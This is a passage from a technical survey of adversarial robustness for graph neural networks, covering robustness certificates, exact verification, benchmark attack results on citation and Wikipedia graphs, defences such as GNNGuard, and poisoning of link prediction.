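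A certificate guarantees that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. A model that labels every paper as theory would be certified on all of them. At large budgets, a stable prediction may also be over-robust, meaning that it stays the same even when the edits have changed the correct label.

### Relaxing the network

The first certificate for GNNs covers changes to words. In *Certifiable Robustness and Robust Training for Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zügner and Günnemann (2019) take a trained GCN with fixed weights and let the attacker change up to $q$ words in each paper in the graph and $Q$ words in total. In their experiments, $q$ is 1% of the vocabulary, or about 28 words on Cora-ML. This limit is generous, because the average Cora-ML paper contains only about 51 words from the vocabulary.

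The ReLU steps make the exact minimum hard to find. Zügner and Günnemann work out the range of inputs each ReLU could receive under any permitted change. If the range lies entirely above or below zero, the ReLU acts as a straight line and causes no difficulty. Otherwise, they let the output take any value between the ReLU curve and the straight line joining the curve's endpoints over that range. For example, if the input can range from −1 to 3, a true ReLU outputs 0 for an input of 0, but the relaxed version can output anything from 0 to 0.75.

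Everything the real network can do is still possible in the relaxed one, so the relaxed minimum is never higher than the true minimum. If the relaxed minimum is positive, the true margin is positive too. The relaxed problem is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. It lets the attacker change fractions of words, but Zügner and Günnemann prove that some optimal solution uses only whole words, so the lost precision comes from relaxing the ReLUs.

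The method doesn't have to solve the linear program, because any permitted solution to its dual, a second linear program, gives a valid lower bound on the first. Computing the bound from one standard solution takes roughly as much work as running the GCN once per class. The method also uses the dual to find a set of word changes, which it tries on the real GCN. If they change the prediction, the node is provably vulnerable.

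The method could certify only a few nodes with ordinary training, so Zügner and Günnemann added a penalty to the training loss whenever a node's lower bound fell short of a target. The target for labelled nodes was about 2.2, which corresponds to 90% confidence in the worst case. They set a lower target for unlabelled nodes, about 0.4 or 60% confidence, because the model's predicted labels for them may be wrong. In some cases this training quadrupled the number of certified nodes, with little loss of accuracy. The largest graph they tested was PubMed. *Certifying Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks for Node Perturbation* (2024) replaces the linear program with abstract interpretation, a technique from software verification that tracks sets of possible values through a computation.

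Edge changes are harder to handle than word changes because they alter the mixing matrix $\hat{A}$, which stays constant when only words change. In the second layer, $\hat{A}$ multiplies hidden values that also vary, and a product of two unknowns isn't linear. Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Certifiable Robustness of Graph Convolutional Networks under Structure Perturbations*, wrote the problem as a bilinear program and solved it by branch and bound, which splits the range of the unknowns into smaller pieces and bounds each one. The tighter bounds certified up to twice as many nodes as a standard linear relaxation.

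### The worst graph as a decision process

For one family of models, the worst graph can be found exactly. In *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019) studied π-PPNP, a GNN that processes words and links separately. A small network scores each paper from its own words. The prediction for a target is a weighted sum of all papers' scores, with weights from personalised PageRank. At each step, PageRank's random walker follows a link with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise jumps back to the target.

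Changing the links affects only the walker, not the papers' scores. Each paper has a reward $r$, equal to its score for a wrong class minus its score for the target's class. The attacker wants the graph on which the walker collects the most reward. The attacker decides which links to keep at each node, so the task is a Markov decision process, the standard model of choosing actions to maximise long-run reward.

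A classic method called policy iteration solves it. Each round computes the long-run value $x_i$ of standing at node $i$:

$$x_i=r_i+\alpha\cdot\left(\text{average of } x_j \text{ over the nodes } j \text{ that } i \text{ links to}\right).$$

The attacker gains by adding a link from $i$ to a node whose value is above that average, or by deleting a link to a node whose value is below it. Suppose a node links to two others with values of 2 and −1, which average 0.5. Adding a link to a node with a value of 1.5 would raise the average to 0.83, but deleting the link to the −1 node would raise it to 2, so the method deletes that link if only one change is allowed. In each round, the method makes the best permitted changes at every node and recomputes the values. It stops when the changes are the same as in the previous round.

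If the only limit is a cap on the changes at each node, the result is exact. A positive margin proves that the prediction is safe, and a negative margin comes with an altered graph that changes the prediction. The attacker's best links don't depend on where the walker started, so one run for each ordered pair of classes covers every node in the graph. Cora-ML has seven classes and therefore needs 42 runs.

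A cap on the total number of changes makes the decisions at different nodes depend on each other, and Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that this makes the problem NP-hard. They relax it to a linear program, which gives a lower bound but leaves some nodes undecided.

The experiments used Cora-ML, Citeseer and PubMed, and limited the number of links an attacker could change at each node according to the node's degree. At one setting, the limit was one less than the number of links the node had, so a paper with four links could have three changes. Many more nodes were safe when the attacker could only remove links than when the attacker could also add them. The search took a few seconds even with 10,000 links open to change. Training against the worst-case margin raised the share of certified nodes on Citeseer by around 13%, and the model's F1 score rose from 0.70 to 0.72 or 0.73, depending on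 the loss.

These guarantees have two restrictions. The experiments fixed a set of links that kept the graph connected, so the attacker couldn't change them. The method also works only for models whose output is a linear function of PageRank, which includes label propagation but not the standard GCN.

### Voting over random graphs

Randomised smoothing works for any GNN because it uses only the model's predictions. It classifies many randomly perturbed copies of the input and takes the majority vote. If a class wins by a large enough margin, a few adversarial changes can't overturn the vote, though this guarantee doesn't cover the GNN used on its own.

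Earlier versions of randomized smoothing for discrete data flipped every zero and one with the same probability. This fails on graphs, where nearly all entries are zero. On Cora-ML, flipping entries with probability 0.01 adds about 28 random links per paper, while the average paper has fewer than six. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020) solved this in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* with noise that deletes each existing entry with probability $p_-$ and adds each missing one with a much smaller probability $p_+$.

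For example, suppose that $p_-=0.6$ and $p_+=0.01$, rates used for the words in a paper, and that one class wins 90% of the votes. The proof treats the GNN as a black box, so it has to assume the worst classifier that would produce this result, the one whose winning class loses the most votes after the attack.

Suppose first that the attacker deletes one word. The word appears in 40% of the random copies of the original paper, but in only 1% of the copies of the altered one. The worst classifier votes for the winning class whenever the word is present, because those copies nearly disappear after the attack. They supply 40 of the class's 90 percentage points before the attack and only 1 point after it. The other 50 points must come from copies without the word. Their share of all copies rises from 60% to 99%, so the 50 points grow to 50 × 0.99/0.6 = 82.5. The class therefore keeps at least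 83.5% of the votes.

If the attacker inserts a word instead, the word is missing from 99% of the original copies and from 60% of the altered ones, because the noise deletes it 60% of the time. The worst classifier puts all 90 points on copies without the word, so they shrink to 90 × 0.6/0.99, or about 54.5, which leaves the class with a narrow majority. The same calculation for more changes gives the smallest share of votes (%) that the class can have.

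| Adversarial changes | Deletions only | Insertions only |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 83.5 | 54.5 |
| 2 | 72.8 | 33.1 |
| 3 | 55.1 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 25.9 | 12.1 |

The proof guarantees nothing below 50%, so it covers three deletions but only one insertion. For it to cover two insertions, the class would have to win about 98.6% of the votes.

The difference arises because 60% of the random copies lack a given word, so the vote already reflects how the GNN behaves without it. But the copies almost never contain the particular word an attacker might insert, so the vote provides little information about the effect of inserting it.

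The imbalance is much larger for links. In a test that covered links and words together, Bojchevski and colleagues deleted links with probability 0.4 and added them with probability 0.00002, which adds about 79 random links across Cora-ML. At these rates, a class with 90% of the votes is guaranteed to keep at least 75% after one link is deleted, but only 36% after one is inserted, so the proof fails. For this bound to prove that the prediction holds after one insertion, the class would need more than 99.998% of the votes. A second version of the bound also uses the votes for the runner-up and usually does slightly better.

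The certificate is strongest against edge deletions, which is a serious weakness because attackers mostly add edges. About four in five of Metattack's changes are additions, and on a social network it is much easier to befriend a stranger than to end someone else's friendship.

Bojchevski and colleagues point out a partial way around this. Suppose the operator's graph already contains two fake links. Deleting them would restore the clean graph, so a certificate against two deletions proves that the classifier gives the same answer on both graphs. They also tried noise that only deletes links, which certified considerably more nodes against deletion. But the operator can make this check only after the attack, so they can't promise in advance that a prediction will survive. The check also assumes that the model's weights are sound. If the operator trained the model on the attacked graph, the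 answer may be wrong on both graphs.

In their experiments, smoothing a GCN with a deletion rate of 0.6 and an addition rate of 0.01 gave a guarantee that covered an average of 10.0 deleted words or 3.4 inserted ones. With a rate of 0.1 for both, it covered an average of 2.0 deletions or 2.0 insertions. Guarantees were weaker for links than for words, and inserted links were the hardest case. They conclude that none of the GNNs they tested was really robust, especially to changes in the graph.

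The method's main advantage is its range. It handles changes to links, words or both, and it gave the first certificates for classifying whole graphs, tested on 188 molecules. The amount of computation needed for the bound doesn't depend on the size of the graph. The voting takes most of the time because it uses a million random copies, but certifying all the test nodes in Cora-ML took less than 25 minutes. Because the votes are a sample, each certificate holds with 99% probability rather than with certainty.

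### Guarantees for many nodes at once

All of these methods certify nodes one by one, which is too pessimistic against a global attack. Separate certificates allow for a different altered graph against each node, whereas an attacker who wants to lower accuracy has to choose a single graph for all of them.

Suppose ten papers are so far apart in the graph that no single change can affect two of them, and one change is enough to flip the prediction for any of them. If an attacker can make three changes, separate certificates for each paper guarantee nothing, because any of the ten predictions could be flipped. But the attacker can flip at most three of them, so at least seven will stay the same.

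Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, turned this into a general method. It relies on the fact that a GNN with few layers looks only at nearby nodes. In simplified form, it solves

$$\max_{b}\ \#\Big\{n:\sum_{m\in R(n)}b_m\ge\eta_n\Big\}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_m b_m\le\Delta.$$

Here $b_m$ is the number of changes the attacker makes at node $m$, and $R(n)$ is the set of nodes that the prediction for $n$ depends on. $\eta_n$ is the smallest number of changes that an ordinary certificate for $n$ doesn't cover. The maximum is the largest number of predictions that could fail together, and the rest are safe. Allowing fractions instead of whole numbers turns the problem into a linear program. This can only overstate the damage, so the guarantee still holds.

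On Citeseer, the average number of word changes that the guarantee covered rose from 7 to 351, because the graph is sparse and most papers in it are far apart. The gain should be smaller on a dense graph like PolBlogs, or for a model based on PageRank, in which every node can influence distant ones.

A collective certificate may prove that 90% of predictions will hold without identifying which ones, because a different 10% could fail under each attack. This is useful to an operator who cares about overall accuracy, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether their own account is safe.

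### Certificates against poisoning

The certificates described so far assume that the model's weights are fixed, so they only protect against evasion. They don't cover poisoning attacks like Metattack, which change the training data so that the model learns worse weights. A proof against poisoning has to cover every model that training could produce from any permitted version of the data.

*Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks* (Gosch, Sabanayagam et al., 2024) made this possible with the neural tangent kernel. When a network's layers are very wide, training it is nearly equivalent to fitting a much simpler model that predicts a node's class from its similarity to each labelled node. The kernel is the table of those similarities. It depends on the network's design, the graph and the features, but not on the course of training.

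With a suitable loss, the simpler model is a support vector machine, a classifier whose training problem is convex. A short list of equations and inequalities describes its solution exactly. The certificate adds these conditions to the attacker's problem as constraints, which combines the two levels of poisoning into one and avoids retraining. Some of the conditions are either-or, so each labelled node needs yes-or-no variables. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers.

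The 2024 certificate covers changes to node features, including backdoors, in which the attacker alters both the training data and the test node. Changing the features changes the kernel, and the method only bounds that change, so some safe predictions may go uncertified. A follow-up by Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2025), *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, covers flipped training labels. Labels don't affect the kernel, so the certificate is exact for the kernel model. The paper also gives collective certificates and reports an unexpected plateau, a middle range of budgets over which flipping more labels did little further harm in the worst case.

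Neither certificate covers added or removed edges, so neither proves robustness to Metattack. Both are for very wide networks, which ordinary GNNs with 16 or 64 hidden units only approximate. The number of binary variables grows with the number of labeled nodes, so the method is practical only where labels are scarce, as they are in the usual benchmarks.

### Exact verification by search

An exact verifier determines whether any permitted change to the graph would change a trained GNN's prediction, without altering the model. Relaxations, by contrast, leave some nodes undecided, and smoothing replaces the model with a vote. The usual approach to exact verification gives each changeable edge a yes-or-no variable, describes the GNN with linear constraints and passes both to a commercial solver. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025)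 report in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* that exact verifiers have been limited to very small GNNs, with about three layers.

Their own tool, Roblight, replaces the general solver with a simple search. It starts by marking every changeable edge as undecided. At each step it runs two quick tests. The first leaves all the undecided edges as they were in the original graph and checks whether the GNN's prediction changes. If it does, an attack exists and the search ends. The second test computes, layer by layer, upper and lower bounds on every node's values that hold for every choice of the undecided edges. If the lower bound for the predicted class stays above the upper bounds for all the others, no attack exists among the remaining graphs. If neither test is conclusive, Roblight picks an undecided edge and repeats the tests with that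 edge present and with it absent.

The attacker's budget helps tighten the bounds. Suppose a node adds up the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 from its five neighbours, and the attacker may delete any of those links. Without a limit on deletions, the sum could fall to 0. If the attacker can delete only two links, at least three must remain, so the sum is at least 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. In its search, Roblight decides the edges closest to the target first, because they affect its prediction most. It also explores the changed version of an edge before the original, since the change uses up budget and leaves fewer graphs to check.

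Roblight's answer is certain if it finishes, but the number of steps can double with each undecided edge, so it doesn't always finish. Lu and colleagues allowed five minutes per node on a single processor thread. Their graphs ranged from one of 183 web pages to Citeseer, which has 3,312 papers. They also classified whole graphs of molecules, averaging about 18 nodes, and proteins, averaging about 33. They report that Roblight performed much better than verifiers built on general solvers.

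Roblight supports GNNs that combine neighbours by sum, mean or maximum, but not the degree-weighted average used by the standard GCN. It can check insertions as well as deletions, but insertions again make the problem much larger. On Cora, an attacker who can only delete links has 5,429 directed links to choose from, while one who can also add links anywhere has more than 7.3 million ordered pairs of papers. The search can ignore most deletions because they are too far from the target to matter, but an inserted link can connect the target to any paper in the graph.

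## Which nodes and graphs are vulnerable, and why

When a GNN averages over neighbours, a false link has more influence on a node with few real links than on one with many. Suppose a network averages a node's score with those of its neighbours. One false neighbour has a quarter of the weight in the average at a node with two real links, but less than 2% at a node with fifty. If the node and its real neighbours all score −1 and every false neighbour scores +3, it takes two false links to make the average positive at the first node and 18 at the second.

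The second node is no safer in proportion, since the 18 false links are equal to about a third of its real links in number. A high degree protects a node against a fixed number of changes, but much less against a budget that grows with degree. Nettack's original tests used such a budget, which is why even well-connected nodes were easy to attack.

### A benchmark with tuned models

Ngo and colleagues' 2026 benchmark sets a budget of one to five edge changes per target. It also corrects two practices that they criticise in earlier studies. Many of those studies attacked models with fixed, untuned settings, and most picked targets by classification margin or at random, which left out most high-degree nodes.

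The benchmark covers six graphs. Cora, Citeseer and PubMed are homophilous citation graphs, Chameleon and Squirrel are heterophilous graphs of Wikipedia pages, and the sixth is the citation graph of 169,343 papers. For each of the first five, Ngo and colleagues made five random splits, with 10% of the nodes for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing. They tuned every model on each split, trying 2,187 combinations of settings for the GCN. Tuning took most of the study's 453,461 training runs, and the attacks took 98,960.

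Each run has 50 target nodes that the model classifies correctly before the attack. Ten have the highest degrees, ten the lowest degrees, ten the largest margins and ten the smallest margins, and ten are chosen at random. The attacker knows the graph and the training labels and builds a surrogate model, but doesn't know which model it is attacking. The attacks are six published methods and a deliberately naive baseline that Ngo and colleagues designed.

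The table shows the percentage of targets that a tuned, undefended GCN misclassified after one edge change, without retraining. FGA is a gradient attack from 2018.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | PubMed | Squirrel | Chameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 29.6 | 28.1 | 33.7 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 25.5 | 34.1 | 47.7 | 44.0 |
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 34.5 | 29.6 | 69.9 | 58.0 |
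| SGA | 26.3 | 23.5 | 34.3 | 52.0 | 45.5 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 25.6 | 35.9 | 13.3 | 23.5 |
| Naive baseline | 13.2 | 15.2 | 10.9 | 24.9 | 21.9 |

On Cora, Nettack makes the GCN misclassify about 30% of targets, or 33% if the operator retrains the model on the altered graph. These rates are far below the near-total failure in the 2018 tests, but they are harder to dismiss. In the block model that Gosch and colleagues used, one false link changed a node's true class at most 9% of the time at the feature strengths tabulated earlier, so most of the errors on Cora are probably real failures of the GCN.

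The published attacks are hard to tell apart on the citation graphs. Their success rates on Cora span six percentage points, with standard deviations of around four or five. Nettack does better than the others when the comparison includes larger budgets and more models. With two to five changes and no retraining, it had the highest success rate in 36 of 48 comparisons on the citation graphs, with an average rank of 1.64 out of seven. But five changes by Nettack misled the GCN on only 64% of the Cora targets, up from 57% with three.

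Most targets that resist attack have many links. On the citation graphs, attacks on retrained, undefended models succeeded against high-degree targets at rates of only 0.05 to 0.28. The next table shows the percentage of nodes misclassified without retraining, by exact degree, averaged over Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD and over four undefended models.

| Links at the target | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
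| 1 | 88 | 84 |
| 2 | 84 | 83 |
| 3 | 79 | 71 |
| 5 | 61 | 47 |
| 8 | 50 | 26 |
| 10 | 31 | 35 |
| 12 | 47 | 19 |
| 15 | 18 | 1 |

Ngo and colleagues do not report the attack budget for these rates, so the trend is more informative than the levels. The trend is also uneven. Cora nodes with 12 links are more vulnerable than those with 10, but the standard deviation at 12 links is 41 percentage points, probably because few nodes have 12 links.

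Choosing some targets by degree lowered the attacks' success rates by 9.8% on average and by 15% on PubMed. Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier studies overstated how fragile GNNs are. That conclusion is fair for networks in which most nodes have dozens of links. But their averages don't describe a typical node, because 40 of the 50 targets come from one extreme or another. In a citation graph where the average paper has about four links, most papers are in the vulnerable part of the table.

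Tuning also affected vulnerability, but not in a consistent direction. Compared with fixed settings, it changed the attacks' success rates by −16 to +19 percentage points, with an average change of about five. Tuned models were generally easier to attack on Cora and Citeseer, while on PubMed tuning sometimes made them more robust. Tuning usually picks the settings with the best accuracy on clean data, which doesn't ensure robustness.

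On the largest graph, only SGA, PR-BCD and the naive attack finished within the 120-hour limit. SGA made the GCN misclassify 37% of targets with one edge change and 59% with five. These results come from a single split, but they suggest that a larger graph doesn't protect individual nodes. A node's vulnerability depends instead on how many links it has.

### Why harmful edges usually join different classes

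A node's degree determines how much weight a false neighbour gets, and the neighbour's class largely determines whether that weight does harm. Most of Metattack's edge flips lower homophily. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2021) proved a similar result for a simplified model in *How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?*.

Their model is a two-layer linear GNN that takes plain averages. Each node's features are a blurred version of its class, every node has the same mix of classes among its neighbours, and the nodes around the target all have the same degree. If the graph is homophilous, any single edge change that hurts the target must lower homophily, either by adding a link to a node of another class or by removing a link to a node of the target's own class. Changes to the target's own links also do more damage than changes further away, which is consistent with influencer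 attacks being weak.

The converse doesn't hold, as Zhu and colleagues point out. Many changes that lower homophily do little harm, as DICE's weak results showed.

In a heterophilous graph, the kind of edge change that does harm can reverse. Suppose that theory papers cite only experimental papers and vice versa. After one round of averaging, an experimental paper with many links has mostly theory words from its neighbours. After the second round, a well-connected theory paper gets those words back, and the model can classify it correctly.

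An attacker would mislead the model about this theory paper more by linking it to a second theory paper with nine experimental neighbours than by linking it to an isolated experimental paper. The second theory paper averages itself, the target and its nine neighbours, so about 82% of what it passes on is experimental. The isolated paper averages only itself and the target, so the share is 50%. The more harmful link here joins two papers of the same class, but if only isolated papers were available, the attacker would do better to pick an experimental one.

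Zhu and colleagues derive the exact conditions. With $C$ classes and a target of degree $d$, the direction reverses only if $d>C-2$ and the node at the other end has a degree $d_a$ of at least

$$\frac{(d+2)(C-1)}{d-C+2}.$$

The share $h$ of same-class links in the graph must also satisfy

$$h<\frac{d_a(d-C+2)-(d+2)(C-1)}{(d+1)\,C\,d_a}.$$

For example, with five classes and a target that has ten links, the other node must have at least seven. If it has 20, fewer than 8.4% of the graph's links must join nodes of the same class. The limit on $h$ rises as both nodes gain links but stays below $1/C$, the share expected if links were random and the classes were the same size. When either node has few links, the harmful changes are the same as in a homophilous graph.

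These theorems describe single changes to a fixed, linear model, so they cover evasion attacks and don't explain how Metattack spoils training.

### Keeping a node's own features separate

The same analysis suggests a defence. Edge changes can't alter a node's own features, so a model that gives them more weight should be harder to mislead. A plain average gives a node with two links only a third of the weight on its own features. Zhu and colleagues instead set that weight to a fixed number $\alpha$ and divide the rest among the neighbours:

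$$f(A,X)=\left((1-\alpha)\bar A+\alpha I\right)XW,$$

where $\bar A$ averages over the neighbours alone. With $\alpha=0.5$, a false third neighbour gets a weight of 0.17, compared with 0.25 in the plain average. They prove that, on a homophilous graph, any $\alpha$ above the plain average's own weight reduces the damage from a harmful edge.

Real networks do this more flexibly. GraphSAGE places a node's own representation next to the average of its neighbours' and lets the learned weights combine the two. GPRGNN similarly gives a node's own scores a separate coefficient, $\gamma_0$. Researchers had proposed such designs to improve accuracy on heterophilous graphs, and robustness was a side benefit. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on homophilous graphs, models with this design outperformed those without it by up to 40% under attack.

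Ngo and colleagues' benchmark gives some independent support. Averaged over the three citation graphs and all five budgets, Nettack with retraining misled GraphSAGE on 48% of targets, compared with 53% to 57% for the other three undefended models. The gap is modest, and the models also differ in other ways.

### Heterophilous graphs in the benchmark

Simple averaging over neighbours doesn't explain the results on Squirrel and Chameleon. On Squirrel, a single change by PR-BCD misled the GCN on 70% of targets, and five changes misled it on 73%. A page in Squirrel has about 83 links on average, so one more should have little effect on the average.

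Ngo and colleagues don't isolate the cause. One possible reason is that a page's neighbours belong to many classes, so their average gives only a weak signal that a small change can reverse. Another is that their tuning let the GCN combine neighbours by sum, mean or maximum. With the maximum, a single neighbour can set a value however many others there are. The results also varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 11 percentage points for PR-BCD and 15 for FGA on Squirrel.

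Nettack, the strongest attack on the citation graphs, almost completely fails on heterophilous graphs. With one change, it misled the GCN on 2% of the targets in Squirrel and 3% in Chameleon. Ngo and colleagues report an average rank of 5.48 out of seven for Nettack on heterophilous graphs, but it ranks last in almost every comparison in their detailed tables for undefended models. FGA has the best average rank, 1.92.

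A linear surrogate can't be the whole explanation, because SGA also uses one and misled the GCN on 52% of the Squirrel targets. When the naive attack adds an edge, it links the target to a well-connected node, whereas Nettack's scoring usually favours nodes with few links. With two changes on Squirrel, the naive attack succeeded on 65% of targets and Nettack on 1.5%. Links to well-connected nodes may cause these models' errors, although nobody has tested this directly. An attack's ranking on citation graphs is a poor guide to how it will perform on a graph with a different structure.

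### Training nodes as the weak point

A poisoning attacker who wants to lower accuracy across the whole graph has less reason to look for nodes with few links. The labelled nodes matter more, because the model learns its weights from them. *Dealing with the unevenness* (Zhan and Pei, 2022) reports how many of Metattack's edge flips touch a training node on Cora, where 10% of the nodes are in the training set. The share was 99.5% when the attack changed 5% of the edges and 97.7% when it changed 25%. Randomly added edges touched a training node about 19% of the time, as expected by chance.

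Zhan and Pei then tested two restricted versions of Metattack. One could flip only edges that touch a training node, and the other only edges that don't. The table gives a GCN's accuracy (%) after each version changed 25% of the edges.

| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Cora-ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metattack | 52.0 | 55.6 | 42.6 |
| Only edges that touch a training node | 51.6 | 55.5 | 41.6 |
| Only edges that don't | 73.2 | 69.9 | 66.5 |

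The first restriction does not weaken the attack, but the second prevents much of the damage. On Cora, Metattack without access to the training nodes does no better than DICE, which left accuracy at 73.0%. Metattack's advantage over random changes on Cora comes almost entirely from changing the neighbourhoods of labelled nodes.

After the attack, on average 42% of a training node's neighbours in Cora shared its class, compared with 70% for other nodes. The model therefore learns from nodes whose neighbours mostly belong to other classes, then classifies nodes whose neighbours mostly share their class.

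This suggests a defence that takes very little extra work. Zhan and Pei swapped the training and validation sets, so that the GCN learned from a different 10% of the nodes on the same poisoned graph. Accuracy rose from 52% to 79% with 25% of the edges changed, and from 77% to 82% with 5% changed. Like Zügner and Günnemann's experiment with swapped weights, this shows that most of the graph remains usable after the attack.

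The swap works because the attacker prepared for one training set. An attacker who expected the swap could spread the flips over both sets, though this would leave fewer for each labelled node. Zhan and Pei built an attack that uses neither the real labels nor the training set. It estimates classes by clustering the graph, divides the nodes into five groups, and favours flips that are harmful whichever group the surrogate trains on. About 80% of its flips touch no training node.

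That attack has to change far more edges. Changing 20% of Cora's edges gave a GCN an error of 24%, and changing 80% gave 37%. Metattack, which was given the training set, caused an error of 48% by changing 25%. Keeping secret which nodes are labelled would therefore force a global poisoning attack to change many more edges, though secrecy may be difficult on a citation graph with public topic labels.

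### Where feature changes have the most effect

High-degree nodes are hard to fool, but they can be good places to plant false features. Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026), in *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, worked out the best way to spread feature changes over an entire graph. They removed the ReLUs from a GCN with $L$ layers, allowed features to change by fractions, and looked for the change $\Delta X$ that moves the scores furthest:

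$$\max_{\Delta X}\ \lVert\hat A^L\,\Delta X\,W\rVert_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert\Delta X\rVert_F^2\le\gamma.$$

Here $W$ is the product of all the layers' weights and $\gamma$ limits the sum of the squared changes. The solution has a closed form:

$$\Delta X^*=\sqrt{\gamma}\;\frac{\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1}{\lVert\tilde D^{1/2}\mathbf 1\rVert}\;w_1^\top.$$

The fraction is a column with one number per node, proportional to the square root of the node's degree (counting its self-link). The row $w_1^\top$ is the combination of words to which the trained weights respond most strongly. The first factor depends only on the graph and the second only on the weights, hence the name "separation principle". Every node gets the same combination of words, in an amount set by its degree. A node with 99 links ($\tilde d=100$) changes five times as much as a node with three ($\tilde d=4$).

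The square root comes from the GCN's weighting. A well-connected node passes its word features to many neighbours but with less weight to each, so its total influence grows roughly with the square root of its degree. Multiplying the vector of square-root degrees by $\hat A$ gives the same vector, so any number of mixing rounds leaves it unchanged.

The proof applies to the linear model and concerns how far the scores shift rather than how many predictions are wrong. On real GCNs, the formula is effective but not always the strongest attack. On Cora-ML it lowered accuracy by 57 percentage points, while an ordinary projected gradient attack with the same budget lowered it by 76. On PubMed the figures were 44 and 64. On three small heterophilous graphs of web pages, the formula caused more errors on average than the gradient attacks. But Mafi and colleagues report that the largest eigenvalue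 of those graphs' mixing matrices is more than 2. For an undirected graph with this weighting, the largest eigenvalue is always 1, so those graphs apparently fall outside the theorem.

How well the changes transfer to other models depends on the data. On Cora-ML and PubMed, whose features were continuous in these tests, changes computed for a GCN did 97% to 104% as much damage to four other GNNs. On Cora and Citeseer, whose features record whether each word is present or absent, they did only 21% to 69% as much, because the models no longer shared $w_1$.

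Mafi and colleagues also derived a version for single targets. With five word changes at the target, it fooled a GCN on 23.0% of Cora targets, compared with 19.5% for Nettack restricted to word changes, and ran about 70 times faster. Both methods score each word by the same formula, so the difference in success may come from other details, such as Nettack's word test.

Mafi and colleagues' theory doesn't cover edge changes. They also use the formula in adversarial training, which raised a GCN's accuracy on Cora under their own attack from 16.0% to 41.3%. But they didn't test the defended model against attacks that use other perturbation directions.

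### Naive attacks on defended models

Ngo and colleagues' naive attack uses no surrogate model or gradients. It flips a coin to decide whether to add or remove an edge at the target. To add an edge, it randomly samples nodes and connects the target to the one with the most edges. To remove an edge, it samples the target's real neighbours and disconnects the one whose neighbourhood contains the most words. On undefended models in the citation graphs, it was the weakest of the seven attacks.

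It often matched or beat the others against defended models. It had the highest success rate in 19 of 45 comparisons on the citation graphs without retraining, and in 18 with retraining. Against GRAND, it came first in 26 of 30 comparisons.

This mainly reflects the weakness of the other attacks. Once a defence has filtered out the edges they chose, what remains of a carefully optimised attack may be no better than a rough guess. Links to hubs also have an advantage against low-rank defences, as the adaptive attack on SVD-GCN showed. In the benchmark, the naive attack ranked second against GARNET, which also keeps only a few leading singular components of the graph.

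### Why GNNGuard comes out best

GNNGuard was the most robust defence on the citation graphs. With one edge changed, the attacks succeeded on an average of 5.0% of targets without retraining and 5.9% with retraining. With five edges changed, the average across both settings was 17.6%. This seems to contradict Mujkanovic and colleagues, who found that popular defences, including GNNGuard, lost most of their benefit under adaptive attacks.

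The two studies assume different attackers. Ngo and colleagues exclude attacks designed to evade a particular defence, because they assume that neither side knows the other's method. GNNGuard may well stop someone who runs a standard attack, but its success here doesn't show that it would stop someone who had studied its filter.

Ngo and colleagues ran PR-BCD directly on some defended models and found little difference from the version with a fixed surrogate. That doesn't settle the question, because PR-BCD relies on gradients, and GNNGuard's filter blocks them unless the attacker works around it.

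On Chameleon, GNNGuard has a perfect score because no attack changed any of its predictions at any budget. Linked pages in this dataset are so dissimilar that GNNGuard deletes every edge, and a model that uses no edges is immune to edge changes. The benchmark attacks only nodes that the model already classifies correctly, so the score doesn't reflect any accuracy lost by discarding the graph. Mujkanovic and colleagues' measure avoids this problem by counting only accuracy above that of a network that uses no edges.

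The same caution applies to other low attack success rates on heterophilous graphs. With one edge changed and no retraining, attacks misled GRAND on 3.3% of targets in these graphs, compared with 19% in the citation graphs. GRAND therefore appears more robust on heterophilous graphs, although an appendix to the benchmark describes the change as a deterioration. How meaningful this robustness is depends on how much GRAND still uses the links.

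## Use of these methods on other relational and discrete data

Graphs are also used for tasks other than node classification, such as suggesting contacts or spotting malicious traffic, and researchers have since studied structure attacks in several such settings. Outsiders can rarely edit the whole graph in these systems, so an attacker often has fewer options than on a citation benchmark.

### Poisoning link prediction

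Link prediction estimates which pairs of nodes are linked or ought to be, for example to recommend a friend or a product. A popular model for this task is the variational graph auto-encoder (VGAE), which Kipf and Welling proposed in 2016. It assigns each node a probability distribution over short vectors, draws a vector for each node, and uses these vectors, $Z$, to reconstruct the graph. Training maximises

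$$\mathbb{E}_{q(Z\mid X,A)}\left[\ln p(A\mid Z)\right]-\mathrm{KL}\left(q(Z\mid X,A)\,\|\,p(Z)\right).$$

The first term measures how well the vectors reproduce the links in the graph. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence that keeps the distributions close to a fixed prior $p(Z)$.

In *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction*, Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) attack this model with meta-gradients. They credit Metattack with using meta-gradients against graphs and include it as a baseline. Their attacker sees the whole graph, including features and labels, but doesn't know the victim model's exact architecture or training settings. The attacker can add or remove 1% to 5% of the links before training but can't change features.

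The goal of a targeted attack is to change the prediction for one pair of nodes. The attack loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}}=-w\,Y_t\ln\hat{A}_t-(1-Y_t)\ln(1-\hat{A}_t),$$

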